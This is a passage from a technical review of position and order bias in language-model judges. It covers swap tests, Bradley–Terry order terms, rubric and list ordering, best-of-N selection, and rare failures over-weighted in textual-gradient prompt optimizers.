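The meaning of Yagubyan's figure is much less clear, because the paper defines "A" in two ways: as the answer presented first, and as the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote, with B written by GPT-4o. If the order was random, GPT-4o-mini's answer can't always have been first.

The verdicts at temperature 0 suggest that "A" means the answer by GPT-4o-mini rather than the first position. If "A" meant the first position, then whenever the judge preferred one answer for its content, its verdict would switch between A and B as that answer changed places. Over ten runs in random order, about 38 per cent of the verdicts would differ from the most common one. The actual average was 2.8 per cent, so the judge must have chosen by position, regardless of content, on nearly every question. That is hard to believe of a model that picked the right answer in 68 per cent of the direct comparisons in the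 adversarial test by Jeong and colleagues. If "A" means the answer by GPT-4o-mini, the 2.8 per cent rate means only that the same answer usually won from either position.

On this reading, 21 of 29 is how often GPT-4o-mini preferred its own answer to GPT-4o's, and the low rate at temperature 0 indicates very little position bias. Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference could partly explain the result. This explanation fits less well with the scores the judges gave when they rated the answers separately, since both sets averaged about the same (9.3 and 9.4 out of 10), although such scores can hide small differences. The program may also have failed to randomise the order as intended, in which case self-preference and position can't be separated. The code and data are public, so other researchers could check this.

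Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found that GPT-4o-mini strongly preferred the second item in pairs of equal quality. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found that the same model's preference depends on how good the options are. When it compared CVs, it favoured the first if both were in the top of four quality tiers and the second in the lower three. When it chose colours for a child's room, it favoured the first in the top two tiers and the second in the bottom two.

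The studies' results may therefore really conflict, and Yagubyan's highly rated answers are the kind for which one would expect a preference for the first position. But unlike the 273 pairs, the 21 questions probably don't measure a position effect. Overall, GPT-4o-mini usually seems to favour the second answer, except when both are very good.

### Breaking ties and distorting preferences

When a judge finds no difference between two answers but must pick one, always picking the first is no worse than tossing a coin, as long as neither competitor always comes first. The problem is more serious when the order makes the judge pick an answer it would otherwise rate lower. A swap test at temperature 0 can produce exactly the same verdicts in both cases.

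Yin and colleagues separate them by repeating the comparison at temperature 1, with each order used equally often. They define three kinds of preference by how often the model picks option A over both orders combined:

| | Picks A at temperature 0 | Picks A at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for A | About 100% | More than 50% |
| Fragile preference for A | About 50% | More than 50% |
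| Indifference | About 50% | 50% |

Their numerical example shows why the higher temperature helps. A model values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0 it always picks the first option (A by 5.2 to 5.1, or B by 5.3 to 5), so it seems indifferent. Temperature 1 adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's value. The model then picks B 87.5 per cent of the time when B comes first and 37.5 per cent when B comes last. Averaged over both orders, it picks B 62.5 per cent of the time, which reveals its preference.

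The researchers tried this on three models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B) and four tiers of colours. At temperature 0, every model picked by position at least 98 per cent of the time in every tier. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 combinations of model and tier showed a statistically significant preference for one colour over another, when fewer than one would be expected to by chance. In one case with CVs, the model picked one candidate 1.5 times as often as the other, even though its choice at temperature 0 depended on the order.

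These results are good evidence that position can override preferences as well as break ties. However, these are only the model's preferences, and the experiment doesn't show that the colour it preferred was better for a child's room. Indifference is also hard to establish, because a very weak preference produces nearly the same results. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 52 per cent from 50 per cent would take about 5,000 runs.

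The method conflicts with the usual advice, repeated by Yagubyan, to run judges at temperature 0. Lower temperatures make verdicts more repeatable. But if a judge has a fragile preference, running it at temperature 0 with the answers in random order gives an even split however many times a developer repeats it, so the developer can't tell which answer it prefers.

Allowing ties gives the judge another way to express indifference. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show how often an evaluator sees a tie. For example, an evaluator that picks A in 60 per cent of forced choices might never see a tie. It might also see a tie half the time, prefer A 30 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, and split the ties in the same 3:2 ratio. A judge may still rarely declare a tie when allowed to, as Tripathi and colleagues found with answers that followed every instruction.

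### Simple remedies

Zheng and colleagues suggested two ways to deal with position bias. A developer can run each comparison in both orders and declare a tie unless the same answer wins both times, or randomise the order and rely on the bias cancelling out over many comparisons. Both methods stop a competitor from gaining an advantage by always coming first. Running both orders also discards some real differences, because any preference that changes with the order becomes a tie.

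Changing the prompt is less dependable. Giving GPT-4 three examples of good judgments raised its consistency from 65 to 77.5 per cent, but made each call four times as expensive, and Zheng and colleagues warned that a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Telling the judge to avoid bias can make it more biased. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, reports in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* that one such instruction led a model to choose option A only 26.6 per cent of the time, though its choices had been more balanced without it.

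A majority vote over many runs reduces noise. In Yagubyan's data, 11 runs were enough on average to match the verdict of all 50 with 95 per cent probability. Voting doesn't remove a bias that affects every run, so the runs also need to be split between the two orders.

### A statistical model with an order term

Instead of cancelling the order effect, a researcher can estimate it. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into scores, gives each answer a score $s$ and assumes that the difference between two scores determines the odds of winning. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use a version with an extra term for order. If $p$ is the probability that a judge prefers X to Y, then

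$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = s_X - s_Y + a\,b,$$

where $a$ is 1 if X comes first and −1 if it comes last. The number $b$ describes the judge's position bias and is positive if it favours the first answer. The left side, the log-odds, is zero when $p$ is 50 per cent.

Suppose a judge prefers X in 99 per cent of runs when X comes first and in 40 per cent when it comes last. The log-odds are 4.60 and −0.41. Half their sum, 2.10, is the difference in score, and half the distance between them, 2.50, is the order term $b$. Without the order term, the log-odds would be 2.10, and the judge would prefer X in 89 per cent of runs.

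In the same case, the simpler method of averaging the two percentages gives 69.5 per cent, so X still wins but by a much smaller margin. Another simple method, running the judge once in each order at temperature 0, gives each answer one win, which counts as a tie under the cautious rule. The 89 per cent figure is right only if position shifts the log-odds by a constant amount.

Averaging does less harm if the aim is just to rank the answers. If the model is correct and the judge compares every pair equally often in both orders, the better answer still has the higher average win rate. But Cai and colleagues show that fitting ordinary Bradley–Terry scores to averaged results generally gives the wrong scores when $b$ isn't zero. These errors matter more when a judge has compared only some of the pairs, because the missing results have to be estimated from the fitted scores.

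A developer can estimate $b$ without showing the judge every pair in both orders. If the judge sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X, the score differences cancel when the three log-odds are added, leaving $3b$. But if the developer compares many models with one baseline that always comes first, they can't separate the baseline's quality from the advantage of its position, however much data they collect.

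The order term also makes it possible to compare judges across studies. The table converts the estimates by Zhang and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues into the chance that a judge would pick the first of two equally good answers, if it had to choose one:

| Judge | Chance of picking the first answer | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 75% | Xu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | Xu and colleagues |
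| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 21% | Xu and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | Zhang and colleagues |

The estimate for DeepSeek is compatible with no bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the most extreme: it chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders on only one. The early judges that Zheng and colleagues tested mostly favoured the first answer, but several of the judges here favour the second, so a developer can't assume which position a judge will favour. The two studies also used different tasks, which could affect the figures.

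The main weakness of this approach is that it uses a single value of $b$ for each judge. If a judge favours the first of two good answers and the second of two poor ones, as GPT-4o-mini did in the experiments by Yin and colleagues, the two effects can average out to a $b$ near zero, which would look like no bias and leave both effects uncorrected. A separate term for each task or level of quality would help, but would need more data.

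The order term may help only modestly on real data. Zhang and colleagues tested how well their own model, which also includes human ratings, predicted judgments it hadn't seen. Including GPT-4o-mini's order bias raised the probability that the model assigned to the correct set of judgments by about 14 per cent for summaries. The gain was about 71 per cent on artificial data, where they had made one judge strongly biased.

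A judge without position bias can still disagree with people, so DIAL has a second stage that adjusts the judges' scores using a small number of human comparisons. Ranking 30 chatbots from human votes alone means estimating 29 differences. If people's preferences follow the same overall pattern as the judges' shared ranking, DIAL only has to estimate how strongly they follow it, which is one number. With many votes, the expected error from limited data is then about 29 times smaller. If people's preferences follow a different pattern, collecting more votes doesn't remove the error from assuming the same pattern, so DIAL chooses how much weight to give the human votes by testing how well each weighting predicts votes left out of the fit. Cai and colleagues tested DIAL on more than 410,000 judgments by 21 judges, all collected in both orders, and report that it still worked well when one order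 was more common than the other.

### Biases that comparisons can't identify

It seems natural to add more terms to the model, for example one for a preference for long answers. Xu and colleagues show that this doesn't work in the same way. Their model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_X - \theta_Y + c\,(x_X - x_Y) + \kappa,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge picks X when X comes first, $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, $c$ is the judge's bias towards elaboration, and $\kappa$ is its bias towards the first position.

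Suppose an elaborate answer beats a terse one with log-odds of 1, after correcting for position. Either the elaborate answer is better by 1 and the judge is unbiased, or the answers are equally good and the judge is biased by 1 toward elaborate answers, or the truth is some other combination of quality and bias. Comparing each answer with others doesn't distinguish these cases, because adding any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting it from the judge's bias $c$ leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real judgments, where every value of $c$ fitted equally well. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

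An answer's position can change between comparisons, while its other features, such as how elaborate it is, stay the same. This variation makes it possible to determine $\kappa$ from the data.

The value of $c$ that researchers get from fitting such a model depends on an assumption built into the method, usually that quality and length are unrelated. Xu and colleagues made sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, and made some answers elaborate regardless of quality, so the assumption held. Five answers in each set were entirely correct, and the researchers measured what share of these ranked in the top five. The correction worked well for judges that were biased but otherwise competent. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it raised the share from 50 to 82 per cent.

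With a simulated judge that had no bias, the correction lowered the share from 86 to 79 per cent. Among only 30 answers, the better ones will often be slightly more or less elaborate by chance, which the model wrongly counts as bias. The correction also slightly worsened the results of a real judge with a mild preference for brevity, and it made no difference with the most advanced judges.

The correction does more damage when better answers tend to be longer, because it then removes some of the credit they get for quality. In simulations, it started to do more harm than good once the correlation between quality and elaboration reached 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the setup. This may explain why it helped on LLMBar, where the impressive-looking answers are wrong by design, but not on SummEval or Nectar, which don't have that design.

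Xu and colleagues offer two solutions. A developer can test the correction on at least ten answers of known quality and use it only if it improves the ranking. In 6,000 simulated decisions, no harmful correction passed this check, though the researchers say the true error rate could be as high as 6 per cent. Alternatively, the developer can write a terse and an elaborate version of the same answer and have the judge compare both with other answers. Because only the style varies, the data can determine $c$, just as a swap determines $\kappa$. Unlike a swap, which leaves the wording untouched, this method requires a rewrite that changes nothing but the style.

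## Longer lists, rubrics and many items in one prompt

Two answers have two orders, so a swap test covers both. A list of $K$ candidates has $K!$ orders, which is 120 for five candidates, about 3.6 million for ten and more than $10^{25}$ for 25. Researchers therefore have to test a sample of orders, and the choice of sample limits what they can find out.

### Sampling the orders of a list

The simplest way to test for position effects is to shuffle the list at random many times. If position has no effect, candidates shown first should do as well on average as candidates shown last. Random shuffles give less information about any particular pair, because two candidates in a list of 25 can occupy 600 different combinations of positions, and 20 shuffles cover at most 20 of them.

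Rotation covers the positions with fewer orders. If a researcher keeps moving the first of five candidates to the end, each candidate takes each position once in five orders. But the candidates mostly keep the same neighbours. The candidate that started second, for example, comes straight after the one that started first in four of the five orders. A candidate that does badly might suffer from its position or from following a strong rival.

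Researchers can also keep the rest of the list fixed and move one candidate, such as the correct answer. This gives the clearest evidence of cause and effect, but only for that candidate.

### Choosing from long lists

Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, asked language models to pick the correct option from lists of 5 to 160 options. The tasks included finding the right passage for a question and the right diagnosis for a patient. On 1,000 passage questions, going from 5 options to 160 cut accuracy from 95 to 62 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 88 to 29 per cent for Phi-4-mini, and from 99 to 91 per cent for Qwen3-30B. On the diagnosis task, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 77.5 per cent, and to 49 per cent with 640 options.

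Longer lists contain more plausible wrong options, so some decline in accuracy is unsurprising. But the models also chose more often from the start of the list as it grew. The correct option was equally likely to be anywhere, so a model without position bias should make about 20 per cent of its choices from each fifth of the list. With 160 diagnoses, Llama made 81 per cent of its choices from the first fifth and 1 per cent from the last. The figures were 69 and 3 per cent for Phi, and 46 and 9 per cent for Qwen. The correct diagnosis was in the first fifth only about 20 per cent of the time, so most of Llama's choices there must have been wrong. Even if all its other choices were right, this bias would limit its accuracy to about 39 per cent.

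The models still drifted towards the start of the list when Lin and colleagues reversed the numbering, giving the first option the highest number and the last the lowest. This suggests that the order of the options caused the drift, and not a preference for low numbers like Claude-v1's preference for the name "Assistant A". Length isn't the main cause either. Padding the prompt with up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text lowered Llama's accuracy on diagnoses by 6.5 points on average and slightly raised it on passages.

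*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) found the opposite bias in recommendations. Three models ranked films or books for a user based on the user's past choices. The lists had 15, 25 or 50 candidates, and each model ranked every list 20 times, with the candidates in a random order each time. At all three lengths, Llama 3.2 3B put films in its top five more often when they appeared late in the list.

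The cause of the disagreement is unclear because the two studies differ in many ways. Lin and colleagues had models write the number of one option, whereas Bito and colleagues derived a whole ranking from the probability the model assigned to each candidate's label. The tasks, list lengths and exact models also differed. Both results are still evidence against assuming that models always favour the start of a long list.

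An advantage of reading probabilities is that the same prompt always produces the same ranking, so any change must come from the order of the items. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For lists of 25, average $\tau$ was between 0.58 and 0.70, depending on the model and dataset, so two rankings of the same list disagreed on average on 15 to 21 per cent of pairs, or about 45 to 63 of the 300.

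Another of their measures is harder to interpret. It records how much the preference between two candidates changes depending on which region of the list each is in. Three regions give nine combinations, so 20 orders provide only about two observations of each. As a result, almost any change in the ranking, whatever its cause, can look like a large difference between regions.

These experiments test selection and recommendation, not the judging of answers. In the first study, each passage or diagnosis was either correct or incorrect, and a good recommendation depends on one user's taste. A judge of essays or agent runs usually compares fewer, longer items whose quality differs by degree. The drift towards early options is a reason to test listwise judges for the same problem, but these experiments did not measure it in them.

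### Judges that rank five answers

Two studies from early 2026 did test listwise judges, and they disagree. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, wanted to know whether a model could write at five set levels of humour or persuasiveness. In a preliminary test, a judge ranked the five texts in one response, with the texts in random order. The table shows how often the text shown first was ranked lowest, which should happen 20 per cent of the time by chance:

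| Quality ranked, and how the other quality was set | Rankings | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour alone | 75 | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Persuasiveness alone | 75 | 16.0% | 37.3% |
| Humour, persuasiveness constant | 375 | 38.9% | 72.5% |
| Persuasiveness, humour constant | 375 | 20.5% | 48.3% |
| Humour, persuasiveness random | 75 | 13.3% | 4.0% |
| Persuasiveness, humour random | 75 | 16.0% | 10.7% |

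Labroo and colleagues described this as strong position bias and switched to comparing pairs in both orders, which takes 20 calls instead of one for five texts.

The figures vary too much to be explained by a simple bias against the first position. For Qwen, the rate fell from 72.5 per cent to 4 per cent, far below chance, when the texts varied randomly in persuasiveness as well as humour. The judge's reply listed the lowest-ranked item first, so a judge that partly copied the order of the prompt would produce high rates without being biased against the first text. However, copying doesn't explain the rates below 20 per cent. It is also unclear from the paper whether the two models in the table judged the texts or wrote them. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 as the judge and smaller models as writers, so the two models in the table were probably the judges.

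*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) found that the order of answers had almost no average effect on their ranking. GPT-5.2 ranked answers from five versions of a Llama model to 3,000 questions about public values. It ranked each set five times, in a new random order each time. The correlation between an answer's position in the prompt and its final rank was 0.047, so moving an answer from first to last would lower its rank by about 0.2 places on average. The share of answers ranked first varied from 17.9 to 22.4 per cent across the five positions.

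The different statistics don't account for the disagreement. If the first answer in these rankings had come last two-thirds of the time, and the others had been in random order, the correlation would have been about −0.3. The judge is a more likely reason, since GPT-5.2 is much newer than GPT-4.1, and the two models in the table are even older. GPT-5.2 also listed the answers from best to worst, so copying the order in the prompt would have helped the first answer instead of hurting it. The task may matter too, because five texts by one model that differ slightly in humour are hard to rank, whereas one of the five Llama versions had no fine-tuning and was consistently the worst.

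Order can affect individual rankings even when its average effect is small, just as a judge of pairs can pick the first answer about half the time and still be inconsistent. When GPT-5.2 ranked the same five answers again, the average $\tau$ was 0.776, so two rankings disagreed on about 11 per cent of pairs on average. Sana and colleagues ran the judge at temperature 0 but reshuffled the answers each time, so they can't separate the effect of order from the remaining noise.

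### The order of a rubric

Even when a judge scores only one answer, its prompt may contain lists. A rubric often describes what each score from 1 to 5 means, which makes scoring a kind of multiple-choice question. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of these descriptions affects the score.

They showed each rubric in ten orders, consisting of the five rotations of 1 to 5 and the five rotations of 5 to 1. Every score then appears exactly twice in each position. A judge that gives an answer the same score every time will choose each position 20 per cent of the time, whatever that score is. The table shows how often six open-weight judges chose the first and last positions when they graded news summaries:

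| Judge | First option | Last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The direction of the bias depends on the judge, and a larger model isn't always less biased. GPT-OSS-20B, which served as R2PO's critic, favours the first option. Gemma-3-27B favours the last, so it should score too generously with an ordinary rubric ordered from 1 to 5 and too harshly with one ordered from 5 to 1.

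Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options reduced the average strength of the bias by only 1 per cent, and asking them to reason step by step reduced it by only 8 per cent. Writing the same rubric as prose made the bias about a fifth stronger. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale helped most, reducing the bias by about a third. Scales of three or five points usually produced less bias than scales of two or nine.

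The order of criteria in a prompt can also affect scores. Xu and colleagues asked judges to score several criteria, such as coherence and fluency, in one prompt, and varied the order of the criteria while keeping each scale the same. Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. On a five-point scale, the average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions was 0.2 to 0.5 points for most judges, and the largest gap was 0.80 points. A team that adds a criterion at the top of its rubric could therefore see the other scores change even if the answers stay the same.

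### What this does to best-of-N selection

In *best-of-N selection*, a developer generates $N$ answers to a prompt, has a judge score them and keeps the highest-scoring one. Xu and colleagues tested how the order of a rubric affects this choice, using prompts with four candidate answers each. They compared average scores over the ten balanced orders with those from ten repetitions of the usual order. The top candidate differed on an average of 27 per cent of prompts, ranging from 15 to 41 per cent depending on the judge and dataset.

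An order that raises every score by the same amount can't change the winner. Write the score of answer $i$ under order $\pi$ as

$$S_i(\pi) = q_i + d(\pi) + e_i(\pi),$$

where $q_i$ is the judge's average score for the answer over all orders, $d(\pi)$ is a shift shared by all the answers, and $e_i(\pi)$ is the rest of the effect of the order. When the judge compares two answers, $d(\pi)$ cancels and only the difference in $e_i(\pi)$ matters. This helps explain why GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the weakest average lean, still changed its top candidate on 21 to 38 per cent of prompts.

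These percentages probably overstate how often the winner really changed, because whole-number scores often tie. Suppose a judge gives two answers a 4 each in the usual order, but their scores average 4.1 and 3.9 over the ten orders. If a program breaks the tie in favour of the second answer, the comparison counts as a changed winner, although the judge had scored both answers equally. The paper doesn't explain how ties were handled. It also doesn't compare two independent sets of shuffled orders, which would show how often the winner changes when both scores are averages.

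A changed winner matters more when the gap in quality is larger. Choosing the second-best of two nearly equal answers barely affects the user. The harm is greater when the judge's bias toward a position raises several good answers to the top score, because the choice among them then becomes arbitrary. In training, the same judge may reward a model thousands of times with the rubric in the same order, so its errors would push the model in a consistent direction instead of averaging out.

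A different risk with listwise best-of-N is that the judge neglects part of the list. If a judge considered only the first fifth of 160 answers, the developer would pay to generate all 160 but get only the best of the first 32.

### Counting across many items

Reviewing many items involves judging each one and combining the results. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested 16 models on eight simple tasks that require both, such as counting the positive film reviews in a set. They used only items that all the models had classified correctly when given one at a time, so any mistake with a larger set must come from handling many items in one prompt.

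Performance declined slightly with about 20 to 100 items and collapsed beyond that. At 2,000 items, every model had a success rate below 20 per cent. The decline was more strongly associated with the number of items than with prompt length. Shuffling the items had little effect on average success rates, although the averages could hide changes in individual answers.

The word "collapse" can mislead, because an answer counted as correct only if the total was exactly right. A model that classifies each item correctly 99.9 per cent of the time has a 90 per cent chance of classifying all of them correctly when there are 100 items, 37 per cent when there are 1,000 and 14 per cent when there are 2,000. The total will be right slightly more often, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel. A model could therefore have a very low success rate on 2,000 reviews even if it classified nearly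 all of them correctly.

To find out where the mistakes came from, Chen and colleagues also had models write down a result for every item before giving the total. They call it an *individual mistake* when at least one result is wrong, an *aggregation mistake* when every result is right but the total is wrong, and a *combined mistake* when both kinds of error occur. Some replies skipped or misnumbered items, and at 2,000 items nearly 30 per cent were too badly formatted for a program to read.

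A critic that reviews several rollouts can make the same two kinds of mistake. In the weighted mean $\sum_i w_i R_i$, an individual mistake gives a run the wrong value $R_i$, while an aggregation mistake gives correctly read runs the wrong weights $w_i$. Salience bias is an aggregation mistake. The critic that described a Pong failure as rare and then rebuilt the controller may have made this kind of mistake. But models also got the totals wrong in the counting tasks, where no item was designed to stand out, so a poor summary alone doesn't show that a conspicuous run distracted the critic.

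If the critic writes a usable result for each item, a program can do the counting, which removes aggregation mistakes but not individual ones.

### Earlier scores and later steps

*Anchoring* occurs when an earlier judgment pulls a later one towards it. It could affect a judge that writes several scores in one reply, because the judge generates each score from text that includes the earlier ones. Anchoring could explain the effect of criterion order, but moving a criterion changes its position, the criteria before it and the scores already written, so the experiment can't separate these causes. Sunkavalli found that separate calls halved the halo effect in essay grades, which fits anchoring, but separate calls also remove the other criteria from the prompt. A researcher could test for anchoring directly by fixing the first score in the judge's reply at 2 or at 5 and measuring the effect on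 the second score.

Lin and colleagues use "anchor" in a slightly different sense. They first found the wrong option that a model rated highest, then inserted the correct option at different places in the list. The later they inserted it, the more often the model stayed with the wrong one. They interpret this as an early preference that becomes hard to overturn. But they changed only the position of the correct option, so a general preference for early positions would give the same result. Moving the wrong option as well would show whether the order of the two options matters.

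Researchers can shuffle candidates or criteria, but shuffling the steps of a long agent trace usually produces a run that could not have happened, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If a judge's criticism concentrates on the last few steps, the judge may be overweighting what it read last, or the decisive error may have happened there. Researchers can separate these explanations by planting equally serious errors early in some traces and late in others, then checking whether the judge penalises the late ones more.

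### What it costs to correct for order

The usual remedy is to repeat the review with the list in different orders and combine the results. If the order-dependent errors $e_i(\pi)$ have variance $\sigma^2$, averaging over $m$ random orders reduces the variance to $\sigma^2/m$. Most of the reduction comes from the first few orders, so three should remove about 74 per cent as much variance as ten, and five about 89 per cent.

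In their rubric experiments, Xu and colleagues measured how much each method improved the correlation between the judges' scores and human ratings. Using three different orders gave 70 per cent of the improvement from using ten, and five gave 87 per cent. Repeating the same order ten times gave only 8 per cent, so a developer who pays for several calls should change the order each time. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. The improvement was mainly confined to strongly biased judges, and even their correlation with human ratings rose by at most about 0.08.

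Bito and colleagues compared three remedies for ranked lists. *Bootstrapping* averages the rankings from three shuffled lists. *Sequential selection*, which they call SGS, takes the top candidate, removes it, reshuffles the rest and repeats. *Calibration*, in a method called STELLA, first measures how position affects the model's choices and then corrects for it over several shuffled lists. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B and lists of 25 films:

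| Method | Model calls per list | Pairs in the same order in two rankings | Lists with a relevant film in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 82% | 55.6% |
| Bootstrapping | 3 | 87% | 54.8% |
| Sequential selection | 25 | 91% | 56.3% |
| Calibration | Up to 10 | 56% | 59.2% |

Calibration found the most relevant films but produced rankings that were barely more consistent than random ones. It also gave films in every position a fairly even chance of reaching the top five, so a developer who checked only for average position bias would think the problem was solved. The rankings are probably inconsistent because calibration learns only from the candidate the model ranks first in each shuffled list, which gives little information about the order of the rest. Preparing the correction for lists of 25 also takes up to 18,750 extra calls, because each of 150 sample lists is run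 five times with the relevant film in each of the 25 positions.

Lin and colleagues tried two remedies with Llama 3.1 8B on the task of choosing one correct passage from 160. In one, the model chose from several shuffled lists and then from the winners. This raised accuracy from 57.5 to 76.5 per cent, but it also raised the average number of calls per question from one to 5.76 and the average time from 2.5 to 8.7 seconds. Elsewhere, the paper gives an average accuracy of 54.4 per cent over five repetitions with the same model, dataset and list length, which would be worse than a single call. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

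The other remedy was a knockout tournament, in which the model chose a winner from each small group until one option remained. It reached 71 per cent with 42 calls, the number that groups of five require (32 in the first round, then 7, 2 and 1). It took only 6 seconds because many of the calls ran at the same time. Larger groups generally did better, and groups of 20 would need nine calls. The main risk is that a correct option eliminated in an early round can't return.

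Stopping early saves some computation. The calibration method stops before its tenth list if it has enough information, and the shuffling method skips the final choice if every list produces the same winner. A developer could apply the same idea to a listwise judge by stopping once several random orders produce the same result. This would save the most computation with consistent judges, which need repeated orderings least. A judge that always picked the first position would rarely choose the same output across random orders, so it would run through all the planned orders.

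Training a model to ignore order takes extra work once, in advance, rather than at every review. Bito and colleagues cite several such rerankers, including their own from *One Pass, Any Order* (2026), which is meant to rank a list in one call regardless of its order. This approach suits a team that ranks many similar lists and can train its own model, but it is impractical for a team that uses a judge through an API. A team would also need to test a model trained on film lists on essays or rollouts before relying on it to judge them.

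All of these methods produce a ranking, a score or a choice. A critic's edits are harder to combine, because the average of two sensible revisions may be a bad one. A developer who shows a critic the same rollouts in five orders gets five proposed edits and still has to test each one to find the best, which takes 20 more games per edit in a system like R2PO.

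## Effects in prompt optimizers and agent review loops

R2PO's critic edits the controller for a single game. In a *prompt optimizer*, a language model reads a second model's answers to a batch of questions and rewrites the instructions that produced them. The new instructions affect all of the second model's later answers, including those to questions unlike any in the batch.

### From one failure to a standing instruction

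In TextGrad, a widely used prompt optimizer, one model answers a batch of training questions using the current prompt. A second model compares these answers with the correct ones and writes feedback on how to change the prompt. A third model rewrites the prompt, and the loop repeats with a new batch. Researchers call the feedback a *textual gradient*, after the numerical gradient used to update a neural network's parameters during training.

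In numerical training, a program averages the gradients from a batch of $B$ examples, so each example has a weight of $1/B$, and a step size limits how far the parameters move. Written feedback is not averaged. *AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing systems usually group critiques at random and join them end to end, so the weight of each critique depends on the rewriting model. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that written feedback also has no step size. A rule for a rare fault can therefore take up as much of the prompt as a rule for a common one.

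Sampling can exaggerate a rare fault even if the critic gives every answer equal attention. Suppose a prompt gets 90 per cent of questions right, and one odd fault causes a tenth of its failures, so it appears in 1 per cent of all answers. If an optimizer samples four random failures at a time, about a third of its batches will contain the fault. In those batches, the fault makes up at least a quarter of what the critic reads, which is at least 25 times its share of all answers. Over 12 rounds, the fault has a 99 per cent chance of appearing at least once if the mix of failures stays the same. One appearance may be enough to have a lasting effect, because a rule added in response stays in the prompt until a later edit removes it.

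*STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt that seems to have grown this way. It began as a short instruction to answer a yes/no question, reason step by step, and finish with "True" or "False". After 12 rounds of feedback from failures alone, it was several hundred words long. One rule told the model to define what counts as a project for each entity, with categories such as TV shows, films, specials and spinoffs. This rule is useless for most yes/no questions and presumably came from one about an entertainer. Other rules called for things the model couldn't do, such as consulting a second model. Xu and colleagues attribute the details to specific hard examples, but they don't print the failure behind the rule about projects, so it's unclear whether that failure was especially conspicuous or just happened to be in the batch.

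*Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (Davari, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives a stranger example. The original prompt told the model to answer questions about a table of penguins. The optimized prompt contained its own penguin table, which left out Bernard, one of the four penguins in the researchers' sample question, and a table of giraffes. The optimizer probably copied both tables from a question that removed Bernard and added giraffes. Since each question supplies its own data, the copied tables are redundant and may contradict it. Yet optimization raised average accuracy on this task from 60.5 per cent to between 65 and 69 per cent, depending on the method, so a prompt can contain irrelevant data from one example and still be better overall.

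### Larger and smaller batches

A larger batch should make it harder for one failure to dominate the feedback. *CROP* (Shah, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) compares batch sizes of 1 and 128 in an optimizer that tries to make answers shorter while keeping them correct. It reports that single examples led the optimizer to overreact to the length penalty and remove instructions the model needed to reason.

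Their evidence for this is two object-counting prompts, one produced from single examples and the other from batches of 128. They give no accuracy figure for the first, which told the model to go straight to the answer without restating the problem. The second told it to avoid full sentences and "Simply provide the final sum", which seems at least as likely to discourage reasoning. The problem they describe also differs from salience bias, because the optimizer gave too much weight to one objective, not to one output.

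Shah and colleagues also observed that when Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the prompts instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, it repeatedly overfitted to odd errors in individual examples, apparently even with 128 examples in the batch. Changing its instructions didn't help. Each example's fair weight in such a batch is less than 1 per cent, so this resembles the fixation that Abu Hara and colleagues describe. Shah and colleagues don't count how often it happened, and the one prompt they print from Gemini 2.0 Flash doesn't reflect any particular example. It tells the model to give the answer without explanation.

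In *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum*, Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026) used TextGrad to improve a prompt for algebra problems, with GPT-4o-mini solving the problems and GPT-4o writing the feedback and the new prompts. When the optimizer read all the training examples at once, accuracy rose with the number of examples up to about 50, then fell. At about 110, the examples and their worked solutions filled the context window. Using 350 examples in batches of ten gave a test accuracy more than 1 percentage point above the best result from reading all the examples at once.

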